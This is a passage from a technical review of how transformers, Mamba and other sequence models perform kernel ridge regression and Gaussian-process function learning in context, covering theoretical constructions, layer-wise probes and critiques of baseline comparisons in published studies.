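which is exactly entry i of D⁻¹Kw. Softmax always divides by the sum of its weights, and here that division is the preconditioning.

The other terms, D⁻¹y and λD⁻¹w, depend only on numbers already in the same token, so the feed-forward layers can compute them. These layers compute piecewise-linear functions, so they cannot multiply two numbers exactly. The construction rewrites each product as ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4 and approximates each square with many short line segments.

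A dummy token at the start of the prompt lets the transformer compute 1/sᵢ. Its score against every example is zero, so it adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator. Example i's attention weight on the dummy token is then a = 1/(1 + sᵢ), and a feed-forward layer converts it into a/(1 − a) = 1/sᵢ.

| Quantity | Computed by | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding 1/sᵢ | Attention to the dummy token, then feed-forward | No |
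| D⁻¹Kw | Attention | Yes |
| D⁻¹y, λD⁻¹w | Feed-forward | No |
| Prediction Σᵢ wᵢ k(xᵢ, q) | Attention from the query, then feed-forward | No |

The last row needs feed-forward layers because KRR's prediction is a sum, while softmax attention returns an average. These layers multiply the average by the softmax denominator to recover the sum. The network uses three blocks for preparation, two for each iteration and two to produce the answer, for a total of 2L + 5 blocks for L iterations.

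### How much depth the theorem requires

Yan and colleagues proved that this network can come within a constant times ε of KRR's prediction for any prompt with bounded inputs and labels, and that the constant does not depend on the number of examples, N. The number of iterations grows like log(1/ε) and the width of the feed-forward layers like √(N/ε). Each further digit of accuracy therefore adds a fixed number of layers and roughly triples the width.

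The result assumes that λ grows in proportion to N. In the GP task, the best λ equals the noise variance, which stays the same regardless of prompt length. With λ fixed, the proof needs a depth of order N log(N/ε) and a width of order N^(11/4)/√ε, so doubling the prompt length slightly more than doubles the depth and multiplies the width by nearly seven. Kang and colleagues found a similar depth, n log(1/ε), for their own construction. Longer prompts contain more near-duplicate examples that the solver has to distinguish. In their analysis, the depth grows with n because the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, grows in proportion to n for the Gaussian kernel.

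The number of iterations the theorem requires is much too high to explain a 12-layer network. For 40 examples on the unit sphere with h = 1 and λ = 0.0025, its formula gives more than 300,000 iterations to reach ε = 0.1. A 12-layer network built this way could run only three. Three steps of size 1 on the sphere would leave an error of about 0.28 even with unlimited examples, while KRR's error is below 0.1 with only 40.

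A trained network could use its layers more efficiently, for instance by learning a different step size for each. On the sphere, given enough examples, steps of size 1, about 5 and about 37 would remove the constant, linear and quadratic errors in turn. With 40 examples the eigenvalues are less clearly grouped, but varying the step size could still be much faster than keeping it fixed. The trained networks also had eight attention heads per layer, whereas the construction has one.

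### What trained transformers do at each layer

Yan and colleagues trained a separate 12-layer, GPT-2-style transformer on the five-dimensional task described earlier for each of the three input distributions. Training took 500,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences, and the prompts grew from 11 to 40 examples over roughly the first 30,000 steps.

They then froze each model and trained a separate linear readout on every layer's output at the query to get a prediction at each depth. On 1,280 new sequences from the sphere, the error fell most sharply in the first few layers. By the last layers, it was close to KRR's at every context length shown, from 2 to 40 examples. The error reached KRR's after fewer layers for short prompts than for long ones, which agrees with the theory that longer prompts are harder to solve.

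Because KRR is the best predictor here, its error can tell us more than a typical benchmark. For any other predictor M, the expected squared error splits exactly into two parts:

error of M = error of KRR + average of (M − KRR)²

If a network's error is 0.01 above KRR's, its predictions must differ from KRR's by 0.1 in root mean square. A network with nearly the same error therefore makes nearly the same predictions, at least on prompts like those in the test.

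The group also computed each layer's induced weights, the values of w that best reproduce its predictions, and measured their cosine similarity to KRR's weights. The similarity rose with depth for all three input distributions, and longer prompts generally needed more layers to reach the same level. Control experiments with untrained networks and a different kernel support the finding.

Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the coefficients, though, so a high value doesn't guarantee a good prediction. In the two-point example, the coefficients after three steps have a similarity of 0.99 with the solution, but the prediction is still 28% too low. The agreement in both error and coefficients is stronger evidence than either alone.

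### Five solvers with the same destination

To find out whether the layers follow a known algorithm, Yan and colleagues ran five classical solvers on the same prompts. Plain Richardson iteration, the preconditioned version and conjugate gradient all work directly on the linear system. Conjugate gradient chooses each direction and step length from the data, and the number of steps it needs grows with the square root of the condition number instead of the condition number itself. The other two, gradient descent and Nesterov's accelerated version, minimise the loss

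½‖Kw − y‖² + ½λ wᵀKw

The researchers matched each layer to the step of each solver whose coefficients were most similar to the layer's. This best similarity generally rose with depth for all five solvers, and deeper layers matched later steps. In the last layers the five similarities were almost the same, so the comparison did not favour any one solver.

This is what one would expect, because all five end at the KRR solution. The two-point example shows how different the routes can be:

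| Steps | Preconditioned Richardson | Plain Richardson | Conjugate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The algorithms are hard to tell apart from the last row alone. The data show that the trained networks converge towards the KRR answer layer by layer, but, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, they do not identify which algorithm the networks use. Yan and colleagues single out preconditioned Richardson iteration because softmax naturally performs the normalisation it requires, not because it matched the layers better.

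The trained networks' causal attention is another reason to doubt that they follow the construction literally. In the construction, every example attends to all the others, so each coefficient can depend on the whole prompt. In a causal network, the first example's token has no access to later labels, so it cannot hold that example's KRR coefficient, which depends on all the labels. The network would have to organise the calculation differently, perhaps by doing more of it at the query.

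Convergence speed is a more promising clue to which solver a transformer uses than the similarity of the final answers, since solvers slow down at different rates as the system gets harder. On linear regression, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) uses convergence rates to argue that transformers do better than gradient descent. A second-order method roughly doubles the number of correct digits with each step once it is close to the answer.

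### Constructions with exact steps

The idea that attention layers can carry out kernel regression step by step is older than this construction. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, described a transformer that updates a whole function at each layer:

f ← f + r Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) k(xᵢ, ·)

Every example adds a bump proportional to its current residual. In terms of the coefficients, this is plain Richardson iteration with λ = 0 and step size r. Each example's label slot stores its residual, so each attention layer only has to subtract the latest change. The construction needs no feed-forward layers. If the labels are noiseless draws from a GP whose kernel matches the attention function, the prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of layers grows.

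The exactness depends on attention that uses the kernel values directly. With softmax, each update at an input x is divided by the sum of similarities around x. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting algorithm very similar, but the division changes where it ends up. In the two-point example with step size 1, the first layer's prediction is 0.73, exactly the kernel smoother's. The next two are 0.91 and 1.04, and the limit is 1.44 instead of 1.08. In general the limit is

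k(q)ᵀ K⁻¹ (Dy) / Σᵢ k(xᵢ, q)

which equals the KRR prediction only if all the labels and the query have equally crowded surroundings, or by coincidence. This is why Yan and colleagues store the coefficients separately and undo the division at the end.

Their experiments used inputs on the unit sphere, where the kernel exp(x·x') is a rescaled Gaussian, with at most 14 examples and eight layers. With three layers and six or more examples, softmax attention was more accurate than attention with the matching kernel. With six examples and at least five layers, the matching kernel was more accurate. The authors conjectured that softmax needs fewer steps but uses the examples less efficiently. The shifted limit may partly explain the results, although a trained network can adjust its weights to compensate.

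Cheng and colleagues also examined the weights, which gives more direct evidence of a mechanism than comparing outputs. In three-layer networks trained with 30 examples, the product of the query and key matrices mostly moved towards a multiple of the identity, as the construction requires, though a few matrices stalled some distance away. They proved that weights of this form are a stationary point of the training loss, where the gradient is zero, but a stationary point need not be the minimum. Their restricted architecture also leaves a network few alternatives to learn, so the result may not carry over to a full GPT-2-style model. *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent* (2025) extends the approach to tasks where the inputs and outputs are functions.

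Kang and colleagues add label noise and uncertainty. They run two iterations in parallel, one on the labels to get the predicted mean and one on the similarities k(q) to get the variance. A feed-forward layer then turns the mean and variance into a probability for each of many small intervals. To include λ, they add a learnable linear term to each block, which makes every step exact without a feed-forward approximation.

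| | Yan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Softmax | Kernel values, undivided | Kernel values, with or without division by their sum |
| Label noise | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extra requirements | Dummy token, squared lengths, wide feed-forward layers | Attention function equal to the GP's kernel | Added linear term, access to the attention sums |
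| Individual steps | Approximate | Exact | Exact |

The version with division also scales the added term by the attention sum at each token, a number that a standard softmax layer does not output. With positive noise, it converges to the correct KRR prediction, but it can overshoot and then converge slowly. In the two-point example with λ = 0.0025 and step size 1, the prediction would climb above 1.4 and then take more than a thousand steps to settle near 1.08.

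Kang and colleagues trained 32-layer networks in eight dimensions on prompts of 64 to 128 examples, keeping the general layout of the construction but letting the individual weights vary. Division kept the error stable on prompts of 40 to 200 examples, whereas without it the error rose sharply outside the training range, as one would expect from a step size tuned to the wrong length.

In 16 dimensions, they tested networks with 4 to 32 layers on prompts of up to 1,024 examples. More layers and longer training prompts both improved the predictions, but at a fixed depth the predictions moved further from the exact answer as the prompt grew, as they would for a solver with too few steps. The layout was built in from the start, so the experiment shows that such networks can learn to use the iteration, but not whether ordinary training would produce it.

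## How recurrent and convolutional models handle the task

A recurrent model has to encode the examples in its state before the query arrives, so it cannot compare each example with the query, as attention does. The state must instead hold a summary of the examples that works for any query.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains the usual way around this. Suppose that the similarity is a product of features, k(x, q) = φ(x)·φ(q), where φ turns an input into a list of G numbers. Then

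Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, q) = φ(q) · Σᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)

The sum on the right does not depend on the query, so a recurrent model can add one term to its state for each example and use φ(q) at the end. Matching the Gaussian kernel exactly would take infinitely many features, so the size of the state depends on how many are needed for a good approximation.

### What the state has to store

One workable summary is a list of the function's values on a grid. For a function drawn from a Gaussian process on a long line, the best interpolation from exact values spaced h apart has an average squared error of 0.3% of the variance, compared with 17% for a spacing of 2h. A spacing of about h is therefore enough, which requires about 2/h + 1 values on the interval [−1, 1], or (2/h + 1)ᵈ in d dimensions.

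The examples rarely fall on grid points, so the model has to infer the grid values from noisy labels elsewhere. Let φ(x) now be the list of weights that interpolate from the G grid values to x. Apart from the interpolation error, two running sums contain everything that KRR needs:

- Σᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ), which has G numbers
- Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ, which has G(G + 1)/2 different numbers and records how the examples overlap

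When the query arrives, the model solves a linear system with G unknowns. A kernel smoother of bandwidth h doesn't correct for overlap, so it can replace the second sum with Σᵢ φ(xᵢ), which has only G entries.

| d | h | Grid values | Running sums for KRR | A plain list of 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 8 | 44 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 21 | 252 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25 | 350 | 120 |
| 5 | 1 | 243 | 29,889 | 240 |
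| 20 | 1 | 3.5 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 840 |

At a fixed bandwidth, the grid needs far too many points in 20 dimensions. If h grows like √d, the functions become nearly linear, and 21 coefficients describe most of each one. For short prompts, storing the examples themselves takes much less memory than the grid. The Mamba network in the comparison by Liu and colleagues has 24 layers and embeddings of length 256. With Mamba's default settings, each layer has a state of 8,192 numbers, about ten times what 40 examples in 20 dimensions occupy. The state is therefore large enough at these prompt lengths, and the harder part is reading the right label out of it.

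### Why lookup is hard even when the examples fit

*Integral DeltaNet* (2026) gives an example with three keys (the vectors that identify stored items), which all have length 1 and lie in the same plane. The first is at 60 degrees to each of the others, which are 120 degrees apart, so the first key is the sum of the other two. The correct answer is No for the first key and Yes for the others.

Linear attention, Mamba-2 (a later version of Mamba) and DeltaNet all read their state by multiplying it by the key, so the score for the first key must equal the sum of the other two. If a positive score means Yes and the other two scores are correctly positive, the first is wrongly positive. No rule for writing to the state can avoid this. Plain linear attention gets two of the three wrong, while Mamba-2 and DeltaNet can get only one wrong. Softmax attention can get all three right if its weights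 are sharp enough, because each key is more similar to itself than to the others.

Squaring the similarities also solves this example, even with a plain running sum. Each key's similarity to itself stays at 1, but its similarity to the others shrinks from ±1/2 to 1/4, so the correct label always outweighs the rest. Squaring makes the state larger, because it turns G features into G(G + 1)/2. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) adds second-order features of this kind to a simplified Mamba-2 and reports that the resulting model is as accurate as softmax attention, with memory that stays constant as the sequence grows.

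Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, measured how the width needed for lookup grows. In their task, a model predicts rewards from ten options. Each reward arrives late, together with one of R keys, and belongs to the situation in which that key last appeared. They scored two-layer models on a scale where 0 means ignoring the history and 1 means optimal prediction, then recorded the smallest width that reached 0.8. For Mamba-2, the width is the number of state values per layer.

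| Number of keys R | Transformer width | Mamba-2 width |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 16 | 10 | 256 |
| 32 | 12 | 1,024 |
| 64 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 128 | 24 | Not reached at 16,384 |

Mamba-2's width grows like R². The theoretical lower bound for a simplified class of state space models grows only slightly more slowly than R, so imperfect training may explain part of the steeper growth. The widths come from the best of several runs, and the two architectures had different training schedules.

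Looking up an exact key is harder than the kernel task, where neighbouring inputs have similar labels, so confusing them does little harm. Results on exact lookup are therefore most relevant to the kernel task when the bandwidth is short and the inputs fall into many regions with unrelated values.

Recurrent models do better at lookup by position. In the prompts of Garg and colleagues, inputs and labels alternate, so a model must first pair each label with the input before it. Mamba's short convolution, a weighted sum over neighbouring tokens, can do this in the same layer that updates the state, while attention needs a separate layer. When Arda and colleagues delayed each label by 16 steps, a one-layer transformer did no better than a model that ignored the history. One-layer Mamba-2 could solve the task once its convolution covered 17 tokens and its state was large enough. The smallest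 successful transformer had two layers and used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest successful Mamba-2.

### Theory of regression in Mamba

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, worked out what a single Mamba layer learns from noiseless linear functions. They proved that gradient descent leads to a layer whose prediction from N examples is, up to a constant factor,

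q · Σᵢ α^(N−i+1) yᵢ xᵢ

This is the first of the two running sums, with φ(x) = x and less weight on older examples. The state therefore holds an estimate of the function's coefficients rather than a list of examples. Since α = exp(−(ln 2)/N), the first example counts about half as much as the last. This decay is assumed rather than learned, because the proof fixes the parameter that sets it.

The layer lacks the second sum, so it does not correct for overlap between inputs. Its loss is at most 3d(d + 1)/(2N), which shrinks like 1/N, whereas least squares is exact after d noiseless examples. Jiang and colleagues note that one-layer transformers have a comparable bound. The result does not limit what deeper networks can do. Grazzi and colleagues trained a multi-layer Mamba that came close to a transformer on linear functions.

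Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025), in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, extended the theory to some nonlinear functions. Their targets are polynomials along one hidden direction, y = g(β·x), where β involves only r of the d coordinates. For some polynomials, the average of y times simple features of x is zero, so an ordinary running sum contains no information about β. Mamba's gate depends on the label and multiplies y by a nonlinear function of y, which makes the average nonzero. A feed-forward network then fits g.

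Regardless of the degree of g, about r³ context examples are enough if g is not an even function, and about r⁶ are enough if it is, up to logarithmic factors. Kernel methods need at least d raised to the degree of g examples.

In the experiments, g was a cubic, with d = 32 and r = 8. A 12-layer Mamba and a 6-layer GPT-2 had similar errors when given up to 40 examples. Both beat KRR with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, even when KRR received only the eight relevant coordinates. But this baseline is weak, because two random inputs in eight dimensions are typically about 4 apart, where the kernel is 0.0003, so KRR predicts close to zero for most queries. A wider kernel would be a fairer baseline, although 40 examples are too few to determine the 165 coefficients of a general cubic in eight variables.

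GPT-2 did much worse after training on prompts of only 16 examples, while Mamba barely changed. Oh and colleagues link this to their theory, in which Mamba needs less pretraining data than the known bound for transformers. GPT-2's learned position embeddings may also be responsible, since short prompts never train the later ones.

Either way, these results depend on a hidden direction that is useful to learn. Functions drawn with the Gaussian kernel have no such direction, so this kind of feature learning doesn't help with them.

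### Four implementations on the kernel task

Liu and colleagues trained four networks on their sums of Gaussian bumps, in the version they repaired after the first one proved trivial. Besides GPT-2 and Mamba, they used GPT-2 with FlashAttention and a network with Hyena layers. Hyena replaces attention with long convolutions, in which the weight on an earlier token depends on how far back it is. It also multiplies the results by other projections of the input, so the content of the tokens can affect the output too. The written results are qualitative:

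| Network | Gaussian bumps | Linear functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Better than predicting zero on average, with spikes above it | Smooth improvement |
| GPT-2 with FlashAttention | Poor, with an error peak near 20 examples | Slightly worse than GPT-2 |
| Hyena | No result described | Worse at first, then comparable |
| Mamba | Moderate, better than least squares | Approaches GPT-2 |

FlashAttention computes ordinary attention in blocks so that the graphics processor moves less data. Its output is the same apart from rounding, so the gap between the first two rows must come from numerical precision, training settings or run-to-run variation. Liu's group chose between two learning rates and two batch sizes. They trained with a fixed random seed, so their results don't measure variation between runs.

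Two networks that compute the same function can have results as different as "poor" and "better than predicting zero", so a "moderate" result for Mamba does not support any ranking of architectures on this task.

Least squares is also easy to beat here. In 20 dimensions the labels are mostly noise, and fitting 20 coefficients to 40 labels gives roughly twice the error of always predicting zero. Near 20 examples, where there are as many coefficients as labels, the error of least squares is many times larger. The FlashAttention network's error also peaks near 20 examples, which could mean that it had partly learned a linear fit, although a few unusual test functions could also produce a peak.

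In an earlier and larger comparison, *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained thirteen architectures on several tasks, including linear regression. The results depended on whether they compared each architecture's best runs or its average over runs. On the hardest linear task with 31 examples, the best runs of GPT-2, Llama 2, Mamba and RetNet (a relative of linear attention) all matched ridge regression. On average, Llama 2 was clearly ahead, followed by RetNet. Some older recurrent networks did well only with a few combinations of settings.

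### How models weight earlier and later examples

In the kernel task the examples come in random order, so an example's weight should not depend on its position. Arda and colleagues measured which position weights one-layer models learn most easily. They removed the inputs and gave each model 128 noisy observations of a hidden number, from which it had to estimate the number's current value. In one task the number was constant, so the best estimate gives every observation the same weight. In the other task the number drifted, and the best weights fall by 10% with each step into the past.

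After training each model for only 450 steps, they recovered its weights by regressing its final prediction on the observations. These fitted kernels depend on position in the sequence, so they contain no information about a Gaussian window in input space. The kernels describe the models well, with R² above 0.96 in every condition. They also trained models from altered starting weights that favoured the other pattern. The table shows averages over 20 runs, with errors relative to the size of the best weights and of the best predictions.

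| Hidden number | Model | Error in weights | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Transformer | 6% | 0.003 |
| Constant | Mamba-2 | 49% | 0.006 |
| Constant | Mamba-2, altered start | 21% | 0.002 |
| Drifting | Transformer | 68% | 0.080 |
| Drifting | Mamba-2 | 13% | 0.019 |
| Drifting | Transformer, altered start | 21% | 0.023 |

The transformer learned weights that were too flat for the drifting number, and Mamba-2 learned weights that favoured recent observations even when the number was constant. Changing only the starting weights removed most of the difference, so both architectures can represent both flat and decaying weights. With 1,800 steps, the transformer also learned the decaying weights and still did better than Mamba-2 on the constant number.

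Mamba-2's bias toward recent examples would waste some of the context in kernel regression, because giving early examples less weight has much the same effect as shortening the prompt. It is unknown whether this bias persists after hundreds of thousands of training steps on the task.

### When neighbours in the sequence are neighbours in space

A preference for recent examples helps when successive inputs are close together. In the five-dimensional task of Yan and colleagues, with h = 1 and inputs in random order, copying the most recent label has an expected squared error of about 1.5, which is worse than always predicting zero. If each input instead lies a tenth of a bandwidth from the one before, copying has an error of 0.01. If the inputs also move in a straight line at constant speed, extrapolating linearly from the last two noiseless labels reduces the error to 0.0003. Both rules use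 order locality, or nearness in the sequence, and don't require the model to compare inputs.

The dynamical systems that Liu and colleagues used as a second family of tasks have this property. Their Duffing and Van der Pol oscillators advance by 0.01 time units per step. At a speed of about 1, the noiseless label changes by roughly 0.01 between steps, while the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging the last few labels is therefore nearly optimal for a while and requires no model of the dynamics. Their baselines do not include this rule, so their finding that Mamba excels on dynamical systems could reflect its bias toward recent tokens. They also define the label as a linear function of the system's current state. If the prompt contains that state, as their general setup implies, linear regression would be enough.

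Order can also carry information useful for prediction. Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, studied sequences from linear systems with normal noise. When the system is known, the best predictor is the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of the hidden state after each observation. They proved that a simplified selective state space model can reproduce the filter exactly, and that when the noise is strongly correlated over time, the model has a much lower excess error than predictors that treat the noise as independent. But the transformer in their analysis does little more than average the observations, so the result does not show an advantage over softmax attention.

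A more elaborate rule copies a whole stretch of the sequence. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, had noticed that Chronos, a forecasting model built like a language model, often seemed to predict chaotic systems in this way. They turned the behaviour into a baseline with three steps:

1. Take the last D points of the context.
2. Find the earlier stretch of D points that is closest to them, leaving out the most recent stretches.
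3. Copy whatever followed that stretch, repeating it if the forecast has to be longer.

Parroting is nearest-neighbour prediction with a recent stretch of the series as the query. On 135 simulated chaotic systems with 512 points of context, it forecast more accurately than Chronos and five other pretrained models. Three of those five tended to settle on the mean of the series, which resembles predicting zero on a GP task. Parroting's lead was less consistent on other data. For example, it had the lowest average error on electrocardiograms but the third lowest on turbulence.

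Chronos did better than parroting on short contexts, partly because it continues local trends well, so copying can't be its only method. Because copying scores so well on this benchmark, Zhang and Gilpin suggest testing abilities that copying can't provide, such as inferring a parameter that isn't directly visible in the series.

They also explain how parroting improves with more context. If the system's states fill a region of dimension D′, the distance to the closest earlier state and the one-step error both shrink like L^(−1/D′), where L is the context length. Halving the error takes four times as much context in two dimensions and 32 times as much in five. The estimated exponents for the individual systems agreed well with this rule, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. In kernel regression, the error from copying the nearest example shrinks in the same way, with the input dimension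 in place of D′.

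## Comparing a model with simple predictors

Several simple rules, such as copying the nearest example, can score well on smooth functions. To find out whether a trained model does better, an experimenter runs these rules on the same prompts and plots their errors beside the model's.

### Seven reference predictors

The table gives each rule's expected squared error, measured against the noiseless function, on a task from an earlier section. In that task, GP functions have h = 0.3, examples lie 0.05 apart along a long line, and the label noise has variance 0.1.

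| Reference predictor | Error | What a clearly lower error rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1.00 | Ignoring the labels |
| Mean of all labels | About 1 | Learning only the function's overall level |
| Straight line fitted by least squares | About 1 | Following only a linear trend |
| Label of the nearest example | 0.10 | Copying one example |
| Mean of the three nearest labels | 0.04 | Averaging a fixed handful of neighbours |
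| Kernel smoother with its best bandwidth | 0.021 | A single round of distance-weighted averaging |
| KRR with the true kernel and noise level | 0.017 | Nothing, since no predictor beats it on average |

The mean and the straight-line fit do badly here only because the function rises and falls many times over the input range. If a model's error appears to be lower than KRR's, either the test set is too small or the KRR reference has the wrong settings.

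The "averaging" baseline in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) averages the products xᵢyᵢ over the context, rather than the labels alone, and multiplies the result by the query. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* included this rule because it converges to the right answer on linear functions and is easier to compute than least squares. It can fail badly on smooth functions. For example, if every label is 1 and the inputs are balanced around zero, the products cancel and the rule predicts about 0. Liu and colleagues used the same rule on their Gaussian bumps, together with a least-squares fit that has no constant term, so neither baseline could represent a function's overall level.

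Beating a rule also shows only that the model isn't using that exact rule. When the labels are noisy, for example, a model can beat copying just by shrinking the copied label towards zero, because a copied label keeps all of its noise, however many examples there are. Averaging k neighbours divides the noise variance by k, so a nearest-neighbour rule with fixed k generally never reaches the best possible error, as *Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression* (2019) explains. *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which the labels are random signs with nothing to predict and the error is exactly 1/k.

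### Why the tuned smoother matters most

Both nearest-neighbour rules are local averages with a crudely chosen window, so a model that beats them may simply have a better window. In the example above, a model with an error of 0.03 would do much better than copying and clearly better than the three-neighbour average, but worse than a single attention head with a well-chosen bandwidth.

The kernel smoother is the natural alternative to KRR because one softmax head can compute it, and because the attention scores that Shen and colleagues measured fall with distance. Its predictions are also usually closer to KRR's than those of the other simple rules, so an experimenter who leaves it out of the comparison can't tell whether a model has learned to correct for overlap among examples.

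The smoother's bandwidth needs to be tuned separately for each context length, because a smoother with a poor bandwidth is easy to beat. It is also fair to let the smoother multiply its output by a constant, since an attention head can shrink its predictions too.

The comparison also depends on which data are used to tune the simple predictor. When Ching and colleagues compared their transformer with a local cubic fit, they tuned the fit on each test prompt alone, choosing among ten bandwidths and six ridge penalties. A smoother tuned on the transformer's training functions would have shown how much of the transformer's lead came from its earlier training on the same family of functions.

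Most comparisons do not include the smoother. Liu and colleagues used zero, least squares, three nearest neighbours and the averaging rule as baselines, but neither a smoother nor KRR. Voudouris, Akata and Schulz (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners*, gave six small Llama models up to 199 examples of GP functions and compared them only with a theoretical lower bound on the error. When the labels have no noise, that bound is zero even after one example, which no predictor can achieve, so it does not show how well the models did. The functions had a length scale of 1,000, and the paper does not state the range of the inputs. If the range was much shorter than 1,000, averaging the labels would have been close to optimal.

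### Language models on Gaussian-process functions

A larger study by the same group and a fourth author, *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), does include a simple rule for comparison. It tested pretrained language models that read the examples as text. The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The prompt told the model that it was a number predictor, listed pairs of X and Y, and asked for only the next Y.

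The functions came from four GPs, which combined two kernels with two length scales, ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 8. One kernel was Gaussian. The other was Matérn ½, whose covariance falls as exp(−δ/ℓ) with distance δ and whose functions are jagged, with no defined slope at any point. The group drew 200 functions per kernel for each number of dimensions from one to four, with 50 inputs per function spread uniformly between 0 and 29. A model received between 0 and 49 examples before each prediction. The signal and noise variances were both 0.001.

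The researchers plotted the mean absolute error against the number of examples. For comparison, they used GP regression as a lower bound and calculated the expected error of copying the nearest example's label as an upper bound.

The Qwen models' errors were generally close to those of GP regression and well below the copying curve. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had noticeably lower errors than the smallest one but did not differ significantly from each other. Smoother functions gave steeper learning curves. Akata and colleagues infer from the gap between the models and the copying curve that the models do more than recall earlier values.

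Other model families did much worse on the one-dimensional functions:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3, 8, 70 | Only the largest sometimes beat copying; the smallest had errors well above 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | Better than Llama, with a slight benefit from size |
| Mistral | 7, 24 | Very poor, and the larger model appeared much worse |

All of these are fairly small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so the results say little about the strongest current systems.

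### What beating the copy rules out

The copying rule is a weak opponent when the noise is as strong as the signal. The group scored predictions against noisy labels, so a copied label differs from the target label by two separate doses of noise as well as by any change in the function. At distance d, the variance of this difference is

V(d) = 2 × 0.001 + 2 × (0.001 − k(d))

where k(d) is the covariance. The second term is never negative, so V(d) is at least 0.002 even if the nearest example sits exactly on the query. A predictor that always answers 0 misses by the label itself, and the variance of a label is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. Copying therefore can't beat a constant zero on average, for any of the four kernels or any number of examples.

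For normally distributed errors, the mean absolute error is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. This gives 0.036 for always answering zero and between 0.036 and 0.050 for copying. The next table compares other simple rules after 49 examples in one dimension, using the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 8. The values are approximate and follow from the stated variances, not from the published curves.

| Predictor | Mean absolute error |
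|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.036 |
| Nearest label | 0.036 |
| Half the nearest label | 0.031 |
| Mean of all labels | 0.031 |
| Mean of the three nearest labels | 0.029 |
| Straight line | 0.028 |
| Kernel smoother with its best bandwidth | 0.026 |
| KRR with the true settings | 0.026 |
| The noiseless function itself | 0.025 |

(The table takes ℓ as the bandwidth h. The paper prints the kernel with 2ℓ where the usual formula has 2ℓ², which would make h = 2.8. Some of the rows between copying and KRR would then rise by up to 0.005, but the first two would stay the same.)

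Every rule below the second row beats copying, including a single constant computed from the labels, and always answering 0 matches copying. So if the variances are as stated, the gap between the Qwen models and the copying curve could come from nearly constant answers. Models in the weaker families that fail to beat copying are no more accurate than a program that always prints 0.

The published formula for the copying curve is missing a square root. The supplement correctly gives the expected absolute error at a distance d as √(2/π)·√V(d), but the final integral, which averages over distances, uses V(d) instead of √V(d). With the stated variances, that formula would put the curve between 0.0016 and 0.0032. Noise alone causes an error of 0.025, so no model could get below such a curve. If the variances are right, the code must have included the square root.

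The height of the plotted curves is therefore an important check on the stated variances. Under those variances, the copying curve for ℓ = 8 should settle near 0.036, and no model's average error can fall below 0.025. If the signal variance were 1, the error from copying would reach about 0.05 after 49 examples, while the error from always predicting zero would stay at 0.8, and beating copying would be a real achievement. The paper's description of a penalty of 10 as ten times the range of possible y-values does suggest a larger scale. It implies a range of 1, but 50 labels with the stated variances would span only about 0.2.

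### The evidence that the models use the examples

A model's closeness to GP regression is better evidence than its gap to copying. On smooth one-dimensional functions, always predicting zero gives an error about a third higher than KRR's, so a model that comes close to the GP curve must be using the labels. But in the table, a straight line comes within 0.002 of KRR and a tuned smoother comes even closer, so closeness to the GP curve doesn't show whether a model corrects for overlap or even whether it follows curvature.

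The differences between kernels also support the paper's interpretation. Always predicting zero would give an error of 0.036 on all four kinds of function, regardless of prompt length. Qwen's error falls as the prompt grows, and it falls faster on smoother functions. The drop over the first few examples is weak evidence, because a language model that has not yet seen a label has no information about the scale of the answers, and a steep initial drop may only mean that it has picked up that scale. Improvement between, say, 10 and 49 examples is more informative.

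Two other results are harder to interpret. On functions with the shorter length scale, the models had lower error than GP regression when there were only a few examples, so either the difference was due to chance or the reference was not optimal. Akata and colleagues also found no noticeable difference in error between low- and high-dimensional functions, and they regard the accuracy on four-dimensional inputs as particularly impressive. But with 49 points and ℓ = 8, the best possible error is 0.026 in one dimension and about 0.032 in four, where the points are sparser. A model with the same error in both cases would therefore have an error well above the optimum in one dimension.

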